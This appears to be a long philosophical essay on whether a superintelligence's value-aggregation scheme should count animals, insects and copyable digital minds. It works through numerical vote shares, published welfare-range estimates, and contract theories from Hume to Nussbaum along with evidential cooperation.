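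A simpler mind may be easier to model but harder to extrapolate. A friend who learns that there is only lemonade in the refrigerator already has the concepts he needs to use that fact. A hen has no concept of a planet or a century. The AI would have to add abstract thought to its model of her before the model could have an opinion about either, and the opinion might depend mostly on how the AI did so. One version of the hen might become curious about the stars, while another might want the whole galaxy organized as a dominance hierarchy. It is hard to see what in the original hen would make one of them right.

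Moret discusses a related objection from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that CEV would replace humanity with an enhanced version of itself, because people today would not accept the values they would hold after ten million steps of improvement. Moret answers that the AI changes only models of individuals, so nobody has to die. He adds that even real enhancement can preserve an individual if it happens gradually, leaves old abilities intact and keeps most memories and relationships.

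This is a good answer to the fear of being replaced, but it doesn't show that the model still represents the hen. If the model shares nothing with the hen except a starting point, the AI has given a vote to a creature it invented. Moret's conditions for gradual enhancement could help, because an AI could use them to discard any model that had lost the hen's own likes and dislikes.

The procedure could also enhance the hen in many different ways and count only the wishes that nearly all the enhanced versions shared, as Skade suggests for people. These versions would probably agree about hunger, pain and being crammed into a cage, but about very little else, so the hen would have a say in how hens are kept but not in larger questions, such as what to do with galaxies.

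An AI could reach much the same result without enhancing the animal, by working out what is good for it and counting that as its interest. Scientists already do this in a small way when they measure how much hens want to reach a nest by making them push open weighted doors. This method avoids the strange wishes an enhanced animal might have, and it would work for human babies too. But the designers would have to define welfare, which is the kind of question extrapolation was meant to keep programmers from settling. If welfare is only pleasant feeling, the AI could keep hens drugged in cages. If it includes natural behaviour, somebody has to decide whether a tiger's welfare includes killing deer.

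A third possibility is to appoint a trustee to vote for hens, much as a court appoints a guardian to speak for a child. Unlike a list of interests, a trustee can bargain. She might accept slightly smaller yards in return for an end to beak trimming. This could help hens a great deal in a parliament of delegates, where influence comes largely from such trades.

The trustee still has to know what the hens would want or what is good for them, so she needs one of the other two methods as well. A human trustee's own opinions would also affect the vote, since a farmer, a vet and a campaigner against keeping hens would probably each cast it differently. If humans could dismiss a trustee who asked for too much, the hens would again depend on human concern. An AI trustee with fixed instructions to serve the hens' welfare would be harder to pressure, but also harder to correct if the instructions were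 wrong.

For most animals, an AI trustee that acts on their welfare looks like the safest of these arrangements, because it requires the fewest guesses about minds that never existed. Extrapolation makes more sense for a digital mind that can already talk and reason. It might even help OldSteve, the mind whose maker designed him to consent to a terrible life. If he understood where his sense of duty came from, he might want to stop. But a careful maker could design a sense of duty that survived reflection. OldSteve would then vote for his own suffering, while a trustee looking only at his welfare would vote against it.

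### Might animals want something terrible?

Moret's paper applies Yudkowsky's worry about animals' strange wishes to predators. A tiger wants to kill, so an AI that gave tigers votes might become violent. Moret replies that the tiger's victims would have votes too. The wish to escape extreme suffering is probably the strongest that any being can have, so a plan that made vast numbers of beings suffer would face overwhelming opposition. Prey also greatly outnumber predators, and a tiger that knew more might be content with meat that had never been part of an animal.

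His reply also helps address Yudkowsky's case of animal god-emperors, because their suffering subjects would get votes as soon as they existed and would presumably outnumber the emperors.

The reply works less well when there are few victims. One reader, commenting on the paper, imagined an alien civilization so huge that its members' mild dislike of human existence adds up to more than the human wish to live. An AI that added up everyone's wishes would then kill us. Another reader objected that this is a problem with combining wishes in general, and a human-only CEV could treat a small human minority the same way. But if animals had votes, all of humanity would be a small minority. Moret granted that such cases might be possible and suggested that a superintelligence might find an outcome that satisfied everyone.

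He also considers the objection that giving animals votes would be undemocratic, since most people would oppose it. He responds with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a claim to be represented in it. He adds that people choosing the extrapolation base in an earlier century would probably have left out many powerless humans and thought this sensible. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a majority of humans can settle the matter by vote. But the principle doesn't determine how much each affected being should count, which is the most important question for insects.

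### How much would an insect count?

About ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any time, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Earth Might Be Home to 20 Million Insect Species*. If every insect and every human had one vote, the eight billion humans would hold less than a billionth of the total.

The true number of insects may be much lower. BioNumbers' *Estimated number of insects on earth at a given moment* gives an older figure of 10¹⁸, from the entomologist C. B. Williams. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined measurements from about 500 sites and estimated that roughly 10¹⁹ animals live in the soil. But more than 95% of these were mites and springtails, which aren't insects. That leaves at most about 5 × 10¹⁷ insects in the soil, and animals above ground add little to the count.

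The table shows humanity's share of the vote for both numbers of insects, leaving out all other animals.

| Weight of one insect, if a human counts as 1 | Human share with 10¹⁹ insects | Human share with 5 × 10¹⁷ insects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000008% | 0.0000016% |
| 0.002 | 0.00004% | 0.0008% |
| One millionth | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| One billionth | 44% | 94% |
| One trillionth | 99.9% | 99.99% |

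A twentyfold disagreement about the number of insects matters much less than the weight each insect gets. Changing an ant's weight from a millionth of a human's to a trillionth shifts almost all the influence from insects to humans, and few people have any intuition about which of these weights an ant should get.

Moret's published paper doesn't give weights, but in a passage he cut from it and later posted online, he proposes multiplying the strength of a being's interests by the probability that it is sentient. An ant with a 10% chance of being sentient would get a tenth of the weight it would get if it were certainly sentient. For 10¹⁹ insects to have the same total weight as humans, each insect's weight would have to be reduced by a factor of more than a billion. It is hard to be that sure that insects feel nothing, so most of the reduction would have to come from the strength of their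 interests.

Humans could still do well with a tiny share of the vote, depending on how the AI used the votes. If it divided the 2 × 10²⁰ reachable stars equally among all humans and insects, each would get 20 stars, and Ines, who wants a house and a garden, would be as well off as before. Dividing the Earth's land equally would leave humans much worse off, with about 15 square millimetres each. If the AI chose a single policy for everyone by majority vote, humans would have no influence unless the insects' votes were split.

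### Applying published estimates

The best-known attempt to put numbers on such weights comes from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates*, Fischer (2023) compares animals by their welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst that an animal can feel at a given time, with a human's range set at 1. Fischer assumes that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them.

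Nobody can directly measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so the researchers listed more than 90 traits that might be linked to intensity, such as whether an animal can learn to stop doing something that used to bring a reward. They searched the literature for evidence of these traits in 11 farmed species and scored each trait, mostly as present or absent. They combined the scores using several models and adjusted the results for how fast each animal might experience time and how likely it is to be sentient.

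| | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Middle estimate | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The middle estimate for chickens means that a chicken's best and worst feelings are about a third as intense as a human's. Fischer warns that it does not mean a person is worth three chickens. An AI that added up welfare would still need this kind of number to put chickens and humans on one scale.

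In the farming example, 95 people each gained 1 unit from the practice and 5 carers each lost 5, so it continued by 95 to 25. Suppose the practice also affects 300 hens, each of which would lose 1 unit if she felt things as intensely as a human. With the middle estimate, the hens lose 99.6 units, the total loss is about 125, and the AI stops the practice even though no human has changed their mind. With the low estimate, the hens lose only 0.6 units and the practice continues. The AI's decision changes when a hen's loss counts for about 0.23 of a human's, which is well inside the published range, so the AI can't use the estimates to decide whether to stop the practice.

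For insects, the estimates give a result that almost nobody would accept. The second row of the earlier table uses the middle estimate for a silkworm, the lowest of any species studied, and leaves humans with 0.00004% of the vote. Even the low estimate of 0 may not avoid this problem, because the figures are rounded to three decimal places. A true value of 0.0004 would also appear as 0, and with 10¹⁹ insects it would leave humans with 0.0002% of the vote.

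Fischer calls the numbers placeholders and never intended them to be relied on this heavily. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (2026), Brobin points out that scientists have barely studied some of the animals, so a low score may reflect missing research. He adds that a simple score treats the social life of a shrimp like that of a bonobo, and that a list of 5,000 traits instead of 48 (his count for the main model) would probably favour cleverer animals. Fischer agreed with all these limitations, called the models toy models, and said people should have low confidence in both them and the alternatives. He defended the general approach of not assuming differences between species that nobody can justify.

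One commenter on Brobin's post tried weighting animals by their number of neurons raised to some power, and considered any power from 0 to 2 reasonable. For an insect with a millionth as many neurons as a human, a power of 0 gives a weight of 1, a power of 1 gives a millionth, and a power of 2 gives a trillionth. These weights span the insect table from the top row to the bottom.

The method may not apply to insects like silkworms. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, a forum post about the estimates, reports its author's understanding that Fischer would not use the method for silkworms or anything simpler. The post claims that extending the same assumptions to microorganisms would make them matter far more than all humans and farmed animals. The estimates are therefore more useful for pigs and chickens than for the far more numerous small creatures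 that would decide the vote.

### Would ants replace humans?

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, spent much of a year trying to design an ethical system that gave direct weight to every sentient animal, and decided it was basically impossible. He now thinks an AI built on such a system would drive humans to extinction unless its designers adjusted the weights very heavily.

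Dearnaley's argument is about the resources needed to keep each being happy. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human, according to Smithsonian magazine's *An Estimated 20 Quadrillion Ants Live on Earth*. Dearnaley estimates that one human uses as many resources as ten million ants. If an ant's happiness counts as much as a human's, an AI designed to maximize happiness can produce ten million times as much with the same resources by looking after ants instead of humans. It would humanely let the human population shrink to make room for more ants, perhaps keeping about a hundred people if its rules forbade extinction. It would later replace the ants with something smaller.

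Dearnaley tried giving more weight to larger brains. Humans have roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and ants have 10⁸. Weighting each by the logarithm gives a human 14 units and an ant 8, and ants still outvote humans by more than a million to one. Only a weight that matches an animal's use of resources, about a ten-millionth of a human's for an ant, leaves the AI with no reason to replace one species with another. He admits this is a fudge, chosen because it gives the result he wants.

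He also expects problems for the animals. If the AI saved every animal from hunger, disease and predators, populations would explode, so it would need to supply birth control to whole ecosystems. A pair of salmon produces thousands of eggs, and if they all survived, they could refill a river with siblings. Feeding predators wouldn't always stop them from killing, since well-fed cats still hunt, and many parasites can live only inside a host. Removing predators wouldn't solve this, because deer without wolves multiply and strip the bark from young trees, and in the sea nearly every animal large enough to see is a predator.

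The extinction argument assumes an AI that counts the happiness of ants it could create. Under Moret's rule, only living beings count, so the AI has no reason to make room for ants that don't exist. The living ants might still want what humans have. If humans disappeared and the ants took over their resources, each ant would have about five times as much as before. An ant would probably gain little from that, but there are 2.5 million ants for every human, so the total would favour the ants if each gained more than a 2.5-millionth of what a human lost. The ants would also breed, and their young would vote. So giving insects equal votes would be reckless even under Moret's rule.

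The argument about ecosystems is less convincing. A superintelligence that could foresee that removing wolves would leave many deer starving would have a strong reason to keep the wolves, since the deer would have votes and starving is bad for them. Being unable to help every mite is also no reason to give pigs nothing. The superintelligence could do much less than Dearnaley describes, such as closing factory farms and vaccinating wild animals, long before it worked out how to feed parasites.

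Dearnaley considers a cutoff of about a billion synapses, which would give weight to mammals, birds, most reptiles and many fish, but to almost no insects except perhaps bees. He objects that any such cutoff is arbitrary. It is, but so is a voting age of 18, and limiting weight to one species needs as much justification as limiting it to animals with large brains.

Another solution is to give all animals together a fixed share of the vote, say 10%, however many there are. The number of ants would then not reduce humans' share, although the animals' trustees would have to divide the 10% between species such as pigs and beetles. Dearnaley points out that fixed shares for each species would give the AI a reason to keep populations tiny. If a hundred members of a species count for as much in total as ten billion, the AI can get the same total from fewer animals with more food each. Counting the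 wishes of animals already alive would protect them from a cull, but it might not protect their chance to have young.

Dearnaley thinks a civilization with superintelligence and very advanced technology might eventually succeed in giving all these animals direct weight. He advises against attempting it with the first superintelligence, when a mistake could be permanent, and would leave animals dependent on human concern until then. Moret's list of possible accidents supports this caution. The argument for caution is stronger against giving votes to 10¹⁹ insects than against giving pigs and chickens a small, capped share, which could do little damage to humans even if it were a mistake.

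### Minds that can be copied

The owner of a digital mind could copy it to win a vote, whereas ants can't multiply for that purpose. *Ideas wanted*, an early LessWrong post, asked what would happen to "one person, one vote" if someone could copy a person repeatedly. If a single mind doubled its numbers every day, the copies would outnumber humanity after 33 days. A company could buy an election by building a mind loyal to the company and paying for the computers to run enough copies.

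Extrapolation would defeat some of these schemes. If the copies supported the company only because it had lied to them, they would stop once they knew more. But the company could also build minds that wanted it to prosper as an end in itself.

If the AI fixes its set of voters on a particular day, everybody who can copy minds has a reason to cheat by making as many as possible before then. If it keeps adding new beings, as Moret proposes, they will always have a reason to make more. Moret's voters would decide which minds the AI itself creates, but to prevent this cheating, the AI would also need to control what people do on their own computers.

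Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe several other ways in which digital minds could come to have very large claims. They might need little energy. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much digital life as human life. They might think thousands of times faster than humans, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Someone might design them to feel joy far more intense than any human can, or to have desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

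A reader's response, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticizes the paper for conflating two situations. A crowd of ordinary digital minds may outweigh humanity without any one of them being better than a human at turning resources into welfare. The distinction is useful to a designer because a limit on how much one mind can count would deal with a single mind capable of enormous joy, but not with a billion copies of an ordinary one.

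Scaling every mind's wishes to a common size, so that each has an equal say, doesn't solve the problem of copies either. Shulman and Bostrom add that it could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and that powerful agents might refuse to cooperate on such terms. One could instead set the weights by bargaining power, so that powerless copies would gain nothing from their numbers. But they think this comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right, and it doesn't help people who want to look after the vulnerable.

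In their later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman say that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate how minds are made. Regulation would require inspecting private computers. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. This might work after a superintelligence was in charge, but it would be much harder to enforce during the race before then, when people would gain the most from copying minds.

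They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, so that their makers would gain less by breaking the law. But this would punish the copies for a crime they didn't commit, and it would be especially unfair to a copy whose owner made it to exploit it.

They also suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, such as ownership of an invention. A designer could extend this to voting by giving a mind and all its copies one vote between them, so that copying would bring no extra influence. But the original would lose influence each time somebody copied it, and each copy would gain if the others were deleted. The AI would also have to decide when two copies had grown different enough to deserve separate votes, since copies that had spent ten years in different jobs might agree about very little.

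*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that some points in the *Propositions* are too conservative and too human, as if they were adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world where its basic categories no longer apply. If minds can split, merge and share parts, it may not be clear how many there are to count.

Bostrom and Shulman would also prefer people to create minds whose wishes don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population. This would protect humans from being outvoted by hostile newcomers. On its own, this preference would also suit a slave owner who wants minds that are happy to serve. They therefore add that nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. Applying that rule requires a way to tell whether a program is miserable. Rethink Priorities has built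 an early model that combines different theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and has made a first estimate of how many digital minds there might be by 2050.

The suggestions about illegal and related copies reduce a mind's influence, but a copy with a millionth of a vote can feel as much pain as one with a whole vote. Bostrom and Shulman say that two beings can have the same moral status without having the same political power. In a weighted sum, though, a single weight determines both how much a mind influences the future and how much its suffering counts. A designer who wants to discourage copying without making the copies' suffering count for less would need a separate rule to protect them, which the AI must obey regardless of the vote total.

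## Are there reasons to give weight to those who cannot bargain?

Copied minds could not insist on a rule like that, and hens could not insist on a capped share of the vote. A designer who adopted either protection would get nothing back from the beings it protects. Some philosophers think justice never requires anyone to protect beings who can give nothing in return. They see rules of justice as terms that people accept because each person does better with them than without them.

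### Justice among people who can hurt each other

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they can't resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us at all. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over anything we wanted, and their only protection would be "our compassion and kindness."

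Hume held that rules of justice exist because they are useful. If everybody had more than enough of everything, nobody would need property. In the same way, the strong gain nothing from rules that restrain them towards beings who can't cause them trouble. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980) that Hume added this condition of rough equality to two earlier ones, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness.

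He says this is plainly our situation with animals. Europeans, he adds, thought themselves so superior to American Indians that they threw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, in dealing with them. He also says men in many countries reduced women to something like slavery, though he thought women could usually gain a share of the rights through charm. Neither group was as helpless as his imaginary creatures, but the strong treated both as if they were. If justice depends on a rough equality of power, the strong judge whether a group is too weak to count, and they benefit from deciding that it is.

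Hume's defenders reply that he left the weak out of justice but not out of morality. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) examines how much protection that leaves them. Humanity in Hume's sense is a preference for others' happiness over their misery. It needs no reciprocity, since we can feel it for people long dead and for characters in plays. But Zagorac thinks it "feels extensive, but acts narrow", because we mostly help those close to us. Animals that depend on human concern face the same problem. She also cites the philosopher Brian Barry, who observed that humans would be in the position of Hume's creatures if we met a species with much better technology.

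### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) turns the idea of mutual advantage into a theory of bargaining in which the parties may not start from whatever they can seize. In one of his stories, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves promise to go on serving them. Both sides expect to gain, since the masters save the cost of guards and the slaves escape the whip. But the freed slaves soon stop serving, because only the whip had made those terms worth accepting. Gauthier concludes that rational people will keep to a bargain only if nobody entered it with an advantage gained by making others worse off.

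This restriction seems to help C, the tribe that could secure nothing alone when it divided one unit with a large state and a small company. Under Nash's rule, A could increase its own share by making C worse off if there is no deal. Gauthier would forbid A to count that advantage. But his main reason for A to obey is that other people won't cooperate with someone who takes such advantages, and C has no cooperation to withhold.

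Gauthier lets each party claim only from gains that it helps to produce, so C gets nothing, as it did under the Shapley value. A could claim at most 0.9, leaving B the 0.1 it could get alone, and B could claim at most 0.4. Gauthier's rule minimizes the largest concession, measured as a fraction of what each party hoped to gain. A and B each hoped to gain 0.3 and each give up half of that, so they finish with 0.75 and 0.25. Gauthier accepted that parties like C get nothing, and said that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

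Modern contractarians ask only what people would agree to if they could, so Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, rejects the idea that such beings are left out because they can't sign a contract. He starts from three conditions for inclusion set out by the German philosopher Peter Stemmer (interests, power and reason) and argues that power almost entirely determines who is included. Reason matters because someone who can't control her own behaviour has nothing reliable to offer. The parties needn't want the same things, since we can make a deal if you want the cherries in my garden and I want the pears in yours.

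On this account, some animals might qualify to a small degree. Eggers suggests that horses treat people who feed them differently from people who don't, and so give their owners a reason to feed them. A horse that throws a cruel rider has a little bargaining power, while a caged hen has almost none because she keeps laying whether or not her owner cares about her.

Eggers thinks contractarians reach such harsh conclusions because they define self-interest narrowly. Parties who care about others can agree to protect them. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, Cohen (2016) also argues that the theory is more inclusive than its critics and Gauthier suggest, and can require what we commonly call decent treatment for many animals. Neither defence gives power to those who lack it, so a hen would again depend on other people's concern for her.

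### Babies, pigs and an astronaut's grandfather

Many people would accept such a result for hens but not for babies. This difference is hard to justify by pointing to something hens can't do. A hen can't make a promise or understand a rule, but neither can a newborn, a person with advanced dementia or someone born with a very severe cognitive disability, and nobody thinks we may farm these people. So if farming hens is acceptable, the reason must be something other than their inability to do these things. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases. It applies to any justification based on an ability that all animals lack, because some humans lack that ability too.

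One can resist this argument by accepting that the humans in question have no claims of their own, or by finding some other difference between them and the animals. The philosopher Norcross argues that social contract theory provides no such difference, and that its well-known versions simply assume that animals lack basic moral standing.

Peter Carruthers defends contract theory but takes the problem seriously. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his 1992 book *The Animals Issue*, he imagines an astronaut called Astrid who has left Earth for ever and will never contact anyone again. She has brought her cat, her grandfather and the *Mona Lisa*, which she owns. She gets bored and wants a dartboard. Carruthers would let her use the painting, since nobody else will see it again. Using the cat seems wrong, and using her grandfather, who has become senile, seems worse. But it is hard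 to explain why either would be wrong if only rational agents have moral standing and nobody on Earth will ever be upset.

Carruthers tries several replies on the grandfather's behalf. One appeals to the feelings of relatives, but he thinks this protects a child no better than a car. Suppose I am trapped in a mine because your Mercedes blocks the entrance, and I will have to wait five days for you to move it. I am allowed to destroy the car to get out, however much you love it. No parent would accept the same reasoning about a child.

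He also considers the argument that we would want protection for ourselves because any of us might become senile. He rejects it because many people say they would rather be killed quickly, and because the person left after severe dementia may no longer be the one who made the agreement. The case for protecting babies is easier to make, since harming them can harm the adults they will become, but that reason doesn't apply to the grandfather.

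He accepts two other replies. The first is that humans differ by degrees, with no sharp line between a baby and an adult or between a less intelligent adult and a severely disabled one. If we denied rights to some humans, unscrupulous people might extend the denial to others, whereas the line between humans and animals is easy to see. The second is that many people love their children and parents too much to live by a rule that gave those relatives no standing, so the rule would make society unstable. Yudkowsky gives much the same reasons for giving infants a vote, including that relatives might take offence and that the boundary stays simple.

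One objection is that many societies have practised infanticide without sliding into wider killing. Carruthers answers that long custom and religion held those societies together, and that most of them were close to starvation. He only needs to show that denying babies rights would be disastrous for us.

This is a reasonable reply about modern societies, but it may not be persuasive if a superintelligence is in charge. Carruthers fears a graded rule because most people are not very theoretical and would apply it badly. A superintelligence could apply the rule consistently and stop anyone from abusing it. It might also keep society stable whatever parents felt. The danger of confusion and revolt is therefore a good reason for ordinary lawmakers to protect every human, but a weaker reason for someone designing a superintelligence to do so.

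Digital minds could also blur the boundary around humans. People might make a long series of them, from an exact copy of a human mind down to a program with a single reflex, each slightly simpler than the one before. The slippery slope argument would then support protecting much of the series.

Carruthers explains the cat's case differently in a later chapter, *Contractualism and Character*, where he argues that some actions are seriously wrong because of what they reveal about the person who does them, even if they violate nobody's rights. Astrid shows that she is cruel by throwing darts at the cat. This account gives the verdict most people want, but it makes the cat's pain matter mainly as evidence about Astrid. It would also give less reason to object to an automated farm on which hens suffer because an AI found the cheapest way to produce eggs and nobody asked how.

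### Hiding who is strong

Gauthier's parties know exactly what they can offer and threaten, but other contract theorists assume that the parties lack this knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gauthier as a typical heir of Thomas Hobbes, for whom the contract serves each person's interest. It describes John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon as heirs of Immanuel Kant, for whom the aim is to justify moral standards to everyone.

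In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own sex, class, talents or strength. Nobody can hold out for better terms, because nobody knows whether she has any bargaining power. Rawls argued that people who had to live with the result for the rest of their lives wouldn't gamble. They would choose the society whose worst position was better than that of any other.

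Harsanyi's impartial judge imagines having an equal chance of being anyone, and so compares outcomes by their average utility instead. The table compares three divisions among A, B and C, assuming that each one's utility is the square root of its share, so equal additions to a share add less utility as the share grows.

| Shares of A, B and C | Average utility | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 and 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
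| 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| One third each | 0.58 | 0.33 |

Harsanyi's judge and Rawls's parties would both choose equal shares, although A could secure 0.6 alone. They disagree when hurting a few people benefits many others. If one policy gives 99 people 10 units each and the last person nothing, and another gives all 100 people 9 units each, the judge prefers the first because its average is higher, at 9.9. Rawls's parties prefer the second. The judge may therefore sacrifice someone weak even without knowing who is strong.

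The result also depends on who the chooser might turn out to be. If she knows that she will be A or B, she will give each of them half and C nothing. Rawls's parties know that they are human. Rawls thought that cruelty to animals was wrong, but that strict justice was owed to beings with at least the potential for a sense of justice, which includes most babies but not cows.

Tom Regan objected that if the parties don't know their sex or talents, there is no good reason to tell them their species. Mark Rowlands developed this idea in the late 1990s. Rawls hides a person's class and talents partly because nobody deserves to be born rich or clever. Rowlands points out that nobody deserves to be born human or rational either, so the veil should hide those facts too. The chooser has to be rational while choosing, but she can choose rules for a world in which she might be a hen.

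This can reverse the result. In the farming example, where 95 people gained 1 unit each and 5 carers lost 5 each, someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 people expects to gain 0.7 units from the practice. If she might also be one of the 300 hens, each losing 0.332 units, she expects to lose about 0.07 and will forbid it.

Carruthers accepts that people could set aside their species, just as they can set aside their sex. The veil only stops them from using certain knowledge, so nobody has to suppose that they could really have been hens. He objects that if the veil hid species, and so gave animals equal standing, contract theory could no longer explain where moral ideas come from or why we care about them. He thinks humans constructed morality so that they could live together, and that evolution gave us a desire to justify ourselves to one another because this helped our species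 survive.

The reason a practice began doesn't settle what it should cover now. The Sumerians probably developed writing to keep track of grain and livestock, but using it for poetry isn't a misuse. Carruthers is right, though, that a selfish person has less reason to adopt the wider veil. Someone who wants peace with her neighbours has a reason to ask what they would accept, but she may have no reason to ask what she would accept if she were a hen, unless she already cares about being fair to hens.

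Hiding the choosers' species also brings back the problem of insects. Harsanyi's judge would almost certainly turn out to be an insect, and so would plan mainly for insects unless their feelings were extremely faint. Rawls's parties would ignore the odds and look for the worst life, which might be that of a fish that starves within days of hatching. It isn't clear what a fair society could do about that.

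### Someone to object on their behalf

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. He doesn't use a veil, so the people in his theory know who they are and what they want, but they share the aim of finding principles that others can also accept.

People's love for animals also seems to give animals little protection. Carruthers argues that an animal lover can't reject a principle merely because it conflicts with something she cares about. Other people care just as deeply about how we dress, have sex or worship, and if every such concern were grounds for rejection, every principle could be rejected. At most, we would owe it to animal lovers not to hurt animals in front of them. We could tell someone distressed by what happens inside a factory farm not to think about it.

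Scanlon considers another way to include beings who can't assess a principle, which is to ask whether a trustee speaking for them could reasonably reject it. This trustee can be imaginary, unlike one who votes in a parliament. Scanlon includes humans who will never be able to reason, partly because of their relation to the rest of us. He treats the extension to animals as possible but more open to dispute.

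The test compares objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In Scanlon's example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. If they added up the annoyance of enough viewers, they might conclude that they should leave him there until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as Jones's.

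A trustee could give a hen the same kind of protection. If cheap meat is worth 0.1 to each customer and a hen loses 0.332, her complaint is larger than any customer's, whether there are 95 customers or 95 million. If the meat is worth 1 to each customer, her complaint is smaller than any customer's, even if there are a billion hens. The test protects weak beings from many people who each want something trivial, but it can fail a huge number of weak beings who each lose less than one person gains. For the same reason, insects couldn't override human interests by their numbers. On Fischer's middle estimate, a black soldier fly's whole welfare range is 0.013, so no fly could have a complaint as serious as a person's fear of death.

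Carruthers has three objections to appointing representatives for animals. The representatives would have no reason to settle for less than equality with humans. He sees no good reason to allow representatives for animals but refuse them to plants, mountains and ancient buildings. And appointing them is arbitrary, because the only reason to add them to the theory is that we already believe animals count.

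The first two objections have fairly good answers. A trustee can object only to what is bad for the being she represents, so a hen's trustee could object to a cage but not to the hen's lack of a bank account. A mountain's trustee could object to nothing, because nothing feels good or bad to a mountain. The third objection is harder to answer, because we appoint a trustee for a hen when we already think that what happens to the hen matters. The trustee helps us work out what we owe the hen, but can't prove to someone who doubts it that we owe the hen anything.

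### Who makes the rules, and for whom?

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that contract theories conflate the question of who designs a society's principles with the question of whom the principles are for. The parties to a contract choose rules for living with one another, so the rules are made by and for the same people. Beings who can't take part in the choice are then left out of the rules, or have to wait for the parties to deal with them later.

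Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the social contract*, objects that a theory based on mutual advantage among rough equals covers only "fully cooperating" members of society and marginalizes animals and people with cognitive impairments. Her alternative, the capabilities approach, starts from what a being needs to live with dignity, such as health, freedom from violence and a chance to play. On this view, society owes each being enough of these things even if that being contributes nothing in return.

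Nussbaum's distinction between who makes a decision and whom it is for applies directly to the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky gives pigs no part in making the decision and lets the extrapolated humans decide whether the result is for pigs. On Nussbaum's view, the pigs' claims exist before anybody votes, and a procedure that might ignore them is unjust even if it happens to turn out well.

Nussbaum still needs someone to write down what each being is owed, a task that Yudkowsky expected to get partly wrong. Her list of human capabilities has ten entries. A designer who shared both their worries might write a much shorter list, perhaps only that no being may be kept in agony for another's benefit. That list would omit much of what Nussbaum thinks hens are due, but it would be harder to get badly wrong.

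### Cooperating without contact

All these theories rely on the powerful caring about fairness or dignity. Decision theory offers a reason that might also persuade an agent who cares only about its own goals.

Two AIs with identical code each have to choose whether to help the other at some cost to themselves. They can't communicate. Each would like to be helped without helping, so the usual advice is to refuse. But since they run the same code, each can be almost certain that the other will make the same choice, so if it helps, it should expect to be helped. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation for this reason superrationality.

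Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, applies the idea to civilizations. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things, and who are too far away for us to affect. If we take their goals into account here, that gives us evidence that they are taking ours into account there. Everyone could gain, because working only for one goal in one place eventually has diminishing returns.

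In his model, each agent has a type, which covers its values and its circumstances. The value that an agent of type *t* expects is

u(t→t) + (n − 1) × sum over all types t′ of [p(t′) × u(t′→t)]

Here n is the number of agents, p(t′) is the agent's estimate of the chance that any other agent has type t′, and u(t′→t) is how much an agent of type t′ does for the goals of type t. When n is huge, what the agent does for itself hardly matters compared with what all the others do.

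To see what this means for the weak, suppose there are two types of agent, and each agent can give up 1 unit of its own goal to produce 3 units of the other type's. If a fraction p of agents belong to the other type and everyone cooperates, then, averaged over all agents in the universe, your goal gains 3p units from the other type's help and loses 1 − p units because your own type helps them. Cooperation benefits you if p is more than a quarter.

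Suppose the other type is poor, so that each of its members can give up only 0.1 and produce 0.3. To come out ahead, you would need p to be above about 0.77 if you still gave up a whole unit, but only above a quarter if you also gave up 0.1. So a poor civilization that reasons as you do can still get help, but roughly in proportion to what it can give. A type that can do nothing for anyone else's goals adds nothing to your side of the bargain, however common it is, so you have no reason of this kind to give it anything.

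The argument doesn't cover hens or infants, for two reasons. They can do almost nothing for distant agents' goals, and their behaviour doesn't depend on this sort of reasoning, so your decision is no evidence of what they will do. More surprisingly, it also excludes a prisoner who thinks exactly as you do. Your choice is good evidence of what she would do if she were free, but that is no use to you while she can't do anything.

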